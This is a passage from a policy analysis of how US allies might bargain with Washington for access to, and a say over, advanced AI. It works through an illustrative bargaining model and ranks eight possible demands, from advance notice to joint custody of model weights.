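A threat to supply China is also hard to believe. In its newsletter post on middle powers, Forethought calls siding with China the only alternative that makes sense if the United States denies allies its best AI, but accepts that selling China chips and machines is far outside mainstream politics. The United States could block sales of EUV machines to China because ASML depends on American parts. Japan and South Korea also rely on American forces to deter China and North Korea. China may not be a dependable customer either. Sales there by Tokyo Electron and two other Japanese makers of tools for etching and coating chips fell by nearly 20% in a year as Chinese rivals gained ground, according to TrendForce (2026), citing Nikkei. A more believable threat is that allies will not tighten their controls on China further until Washington offers them something.

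The third threat, a rival project, would need American chips to get started and money that nobody has yet put up.

Forethought replies that governments would be much more willing to take drastic action if they believed AGI was close, and that their threats need not be very believable if their demands are small. The second reply is persuasive for a demand such as advance notice of a ban. The first may not help much, because by the time governments were frightened enough to act, the United States might no longer need them.

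### A small bargaining example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AGI project would be worth 100 if the United States and its allies worked together. Without a deal, the United States would get 80 and the allies 5, so cooperation would add 15. If the two sides split that gain equally, the allies would get 12.5, which is the 5 they would get anyway plus 7.5.

Now suppose the allies wait two years. The United States has built more chip factories and has better AI to run them, so it could get 94 alone. The gain from working together falls to 1, and the allies get 5.5. That is less than half of what they could have had by not waiting, even though the project is worth as much as before.

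| Situation | US without a deal | Allies without a deal | Allies' total with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain now | 80 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Wait until the US needs allies less | 94 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Threat that would hurt the US more | 70 | 0 | 15 |
| Threat that would hurt the allies more | 70 | −10 | 10 |

The last two rows illustrate Dylan's second test by showing the effect of a believable threat. The United States would lose 10 if the allies carried out either threat. In the third row the allies would lose only 5, so making the threat improves their deal. In the fourth they would lose 15, mostly through American retaliation, so they would do better not to make it.

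The model treats the allies as one country, which Washington would not do. It assumes an equal split, but the side in less of a hurry usually gets more. It also assumes that the United States keeps its word. If the allies thought there was a 60% chance of that, and expected to fall back to 5 otherwise, the first deal would be worth 9.5 to them (0.6 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 5). Finally, the model puts everything on one scale, although a vote on releasing a dangerous AI model isn't worth a fixed amount of money to anyone.

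The allies' position may also improve before it gets worse. Machines and memory will probably be scarce until at least 2028, and SK hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply until 2030 or later. Those years may be the allies' best chance to seek concessions that Washington would be reluctant to make, but they shouldn't wait to ask for easier ones, which Washington might grant now.

### Eight demands, from cheapest to dearest

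The table below ranks the demands mainly by how much control each would take from Washington, and to a lesser extent by the money involved. The ranking is a judgement, and some neighbouring rows could swap places.

| Demand | Who could ask | What it could offer | Sign that the promise is hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before access is cut | Any ally that buys American models | The same checks on users that Washington wants | Ministers hear after the company does |
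| Equal commercial terms | The EU, Canada, Japan | An open market and long contracts | Allied customers get models late, or weaker ones |
| Allied evaluators | Britain | Skilled testers and a budget | They never see the newest model |
| Seats on a consultative body | Japan, Australia, Germany | Export controls agreed together | No American draft ever changes |
| Guaranteed compute | Australia, Norway, South Korea | Sites, power or memory | The allied share shrinks when chips are scarce |
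| Equity | Japan, South Korea | Investment | New shares dilute it and dividends never come |
| Votes on major decisions | The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea together | Years of priority in chip supply | Washington calls every disputed decision ordinary |
| Custody | The same four | Jointly run sites, stocked with their chips | The US keeps a spare copy of the weights |

Advance notice is the easiest demand for Washington to accept because the United States could still act as it chose after the notice period. Notice would also spare American companies a repeat of the June shutdown.

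"Equal commercial terms" needs a definition. A strict one would require that allied customers get the same model as American customers, on the same day, at the same price and with the same limits on use. Forethought also wants comparable access for allied armed forces, which would be a larger concession from Washington and probably belongs in a separate agreement. An allied testing institute could check the commercial promise by buying the service in Chicago and in Frankfurt and running the same tests on both every week.

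A company can restrict access it has already sold if its government asks. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, the American satellite company Planet Labs said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request, releasing them only case by case. Customers who had paid for access lost it. An ally should therefore check any AI contract for exceptions "at the government's request" and ask Washington for a written limit on them.

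Skilled officials make the next two demands much easier to win. Dylan's interviewees counted the Dutch government's "small but smart set of officials" among its sources of influence, because they could argue technical points with the Americans as equals. Britain has the same advantage in testing models. Hiring 50 good engineers is much cheaper than building a data centre, and US tariffs can't remove their expertise.

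Guaranteed compute is harder to grant because chips are scarce. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three risks for a country that imports AI: the seller might raise its prices, ration supply or cut the country off. Rationing is hard to prove, because nobody can stockpile AI and the seller can always claim a shortage, as oil exporters do. The contract should therefore specify the number and generation of chips, and the host should meter them itself. It should check supply in the month of heaviest demand, when the seller is least likely to have chips to spare.

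To guard against high prices, Leicht suggests that importers avoid depending on one supplier. A German data centre that could run models from both OpenAI and Google would let Germany switch if one charged too much. To guard against being cut off, he suggests secure national sites for the most sensitive uses and a weaker model kept available somewhere among close allies. He would secure all this through agreements between governments and AI companies, backed by computing power on the importer's soil. Forethought adds that the companies would benefit too, because computers abroad strengthen their position with the US government. An ally could sign such a deal without waiting for Congress, which probably makes it the most valuable item on the list that an ally could get in 2027.

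Equity would be a bigger concession than compute, mainly because it is permanent. It is also the demand allies need least, since they can already buy shares.

Votes and custody differ from the other demands because they would let allies block actions the United States wanted to take. A single ally would have little chance of getting either. Even the four countries with the strongest position in chips would probably get them only from a president who expected AGI soon and worried about losing control of it. These four could ask now for a promise that votes would begin when training runs reached an agreed size, and in exchange offer to reserve part of their chip supply for 2029 and 2030. If the United States accepted the supply but refused to put the size in writing, they would know they could not rely on the promise.

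### One bloc or separate deals

Whether allies gain by bargaining together depends on whether they offer the same thing or different things. If Britain and Australia each offer a site and the project needs only one, Washington can let them underbid each other until the winner keeps almost none of the gain of 15 in the example. If they bargained together, they would get half, 7.5, and could share it.

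Dutch machines and Japanese photoresist are different because the project needs both. If either country could stop the deal, and they split the gain equally with the United States, each of the three would get 5. The two allies' combined share would be 10, more than they would get as a bloc. But two separate vetoes also mean two chances for the talks to fail. The best reason for these countries to join forces is protection, since Washington could punish one of them much more easily than all of them at once.

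Germany belongs in the same group as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The German company Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors in EUV machines, and Trumpf, also German, makes their lasers. Four governments are few enough to meet often, though the EU would have to be involved in anything that affected trade. Britain, Canada and Australia could support the group's demands for notice and equal terms, which Washington would give up little by granting, without being asked to withhold anything themselves.

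Washington has something to offer each of the four separately. It could drop the Match Act's threat to Dutch and Japanese companies, lower Korea's tariffs, or expand Japan's place in the Genesis Mission. Japan and South Korea have also recently used trade against each other. Separate deals are usually quicker, but not always. Leicht notes that a technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which he thought pointed in the right direction, had stalled.

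The members could reduce the temptation to defect by agreeing that any access terms Washington gave one of them must go to all. If South Korea won 60 days' notice, Germany would get 60 days too, so Washington could not buy off one member without offering the same terms to the rest. Washington would have to accept the clause in each agreement, and it would then be less willing to offer anyone generous terms. The clause should therefore cover only notice, prices and release dates, and leave each country free to negotiate its own terms on sites and investment.
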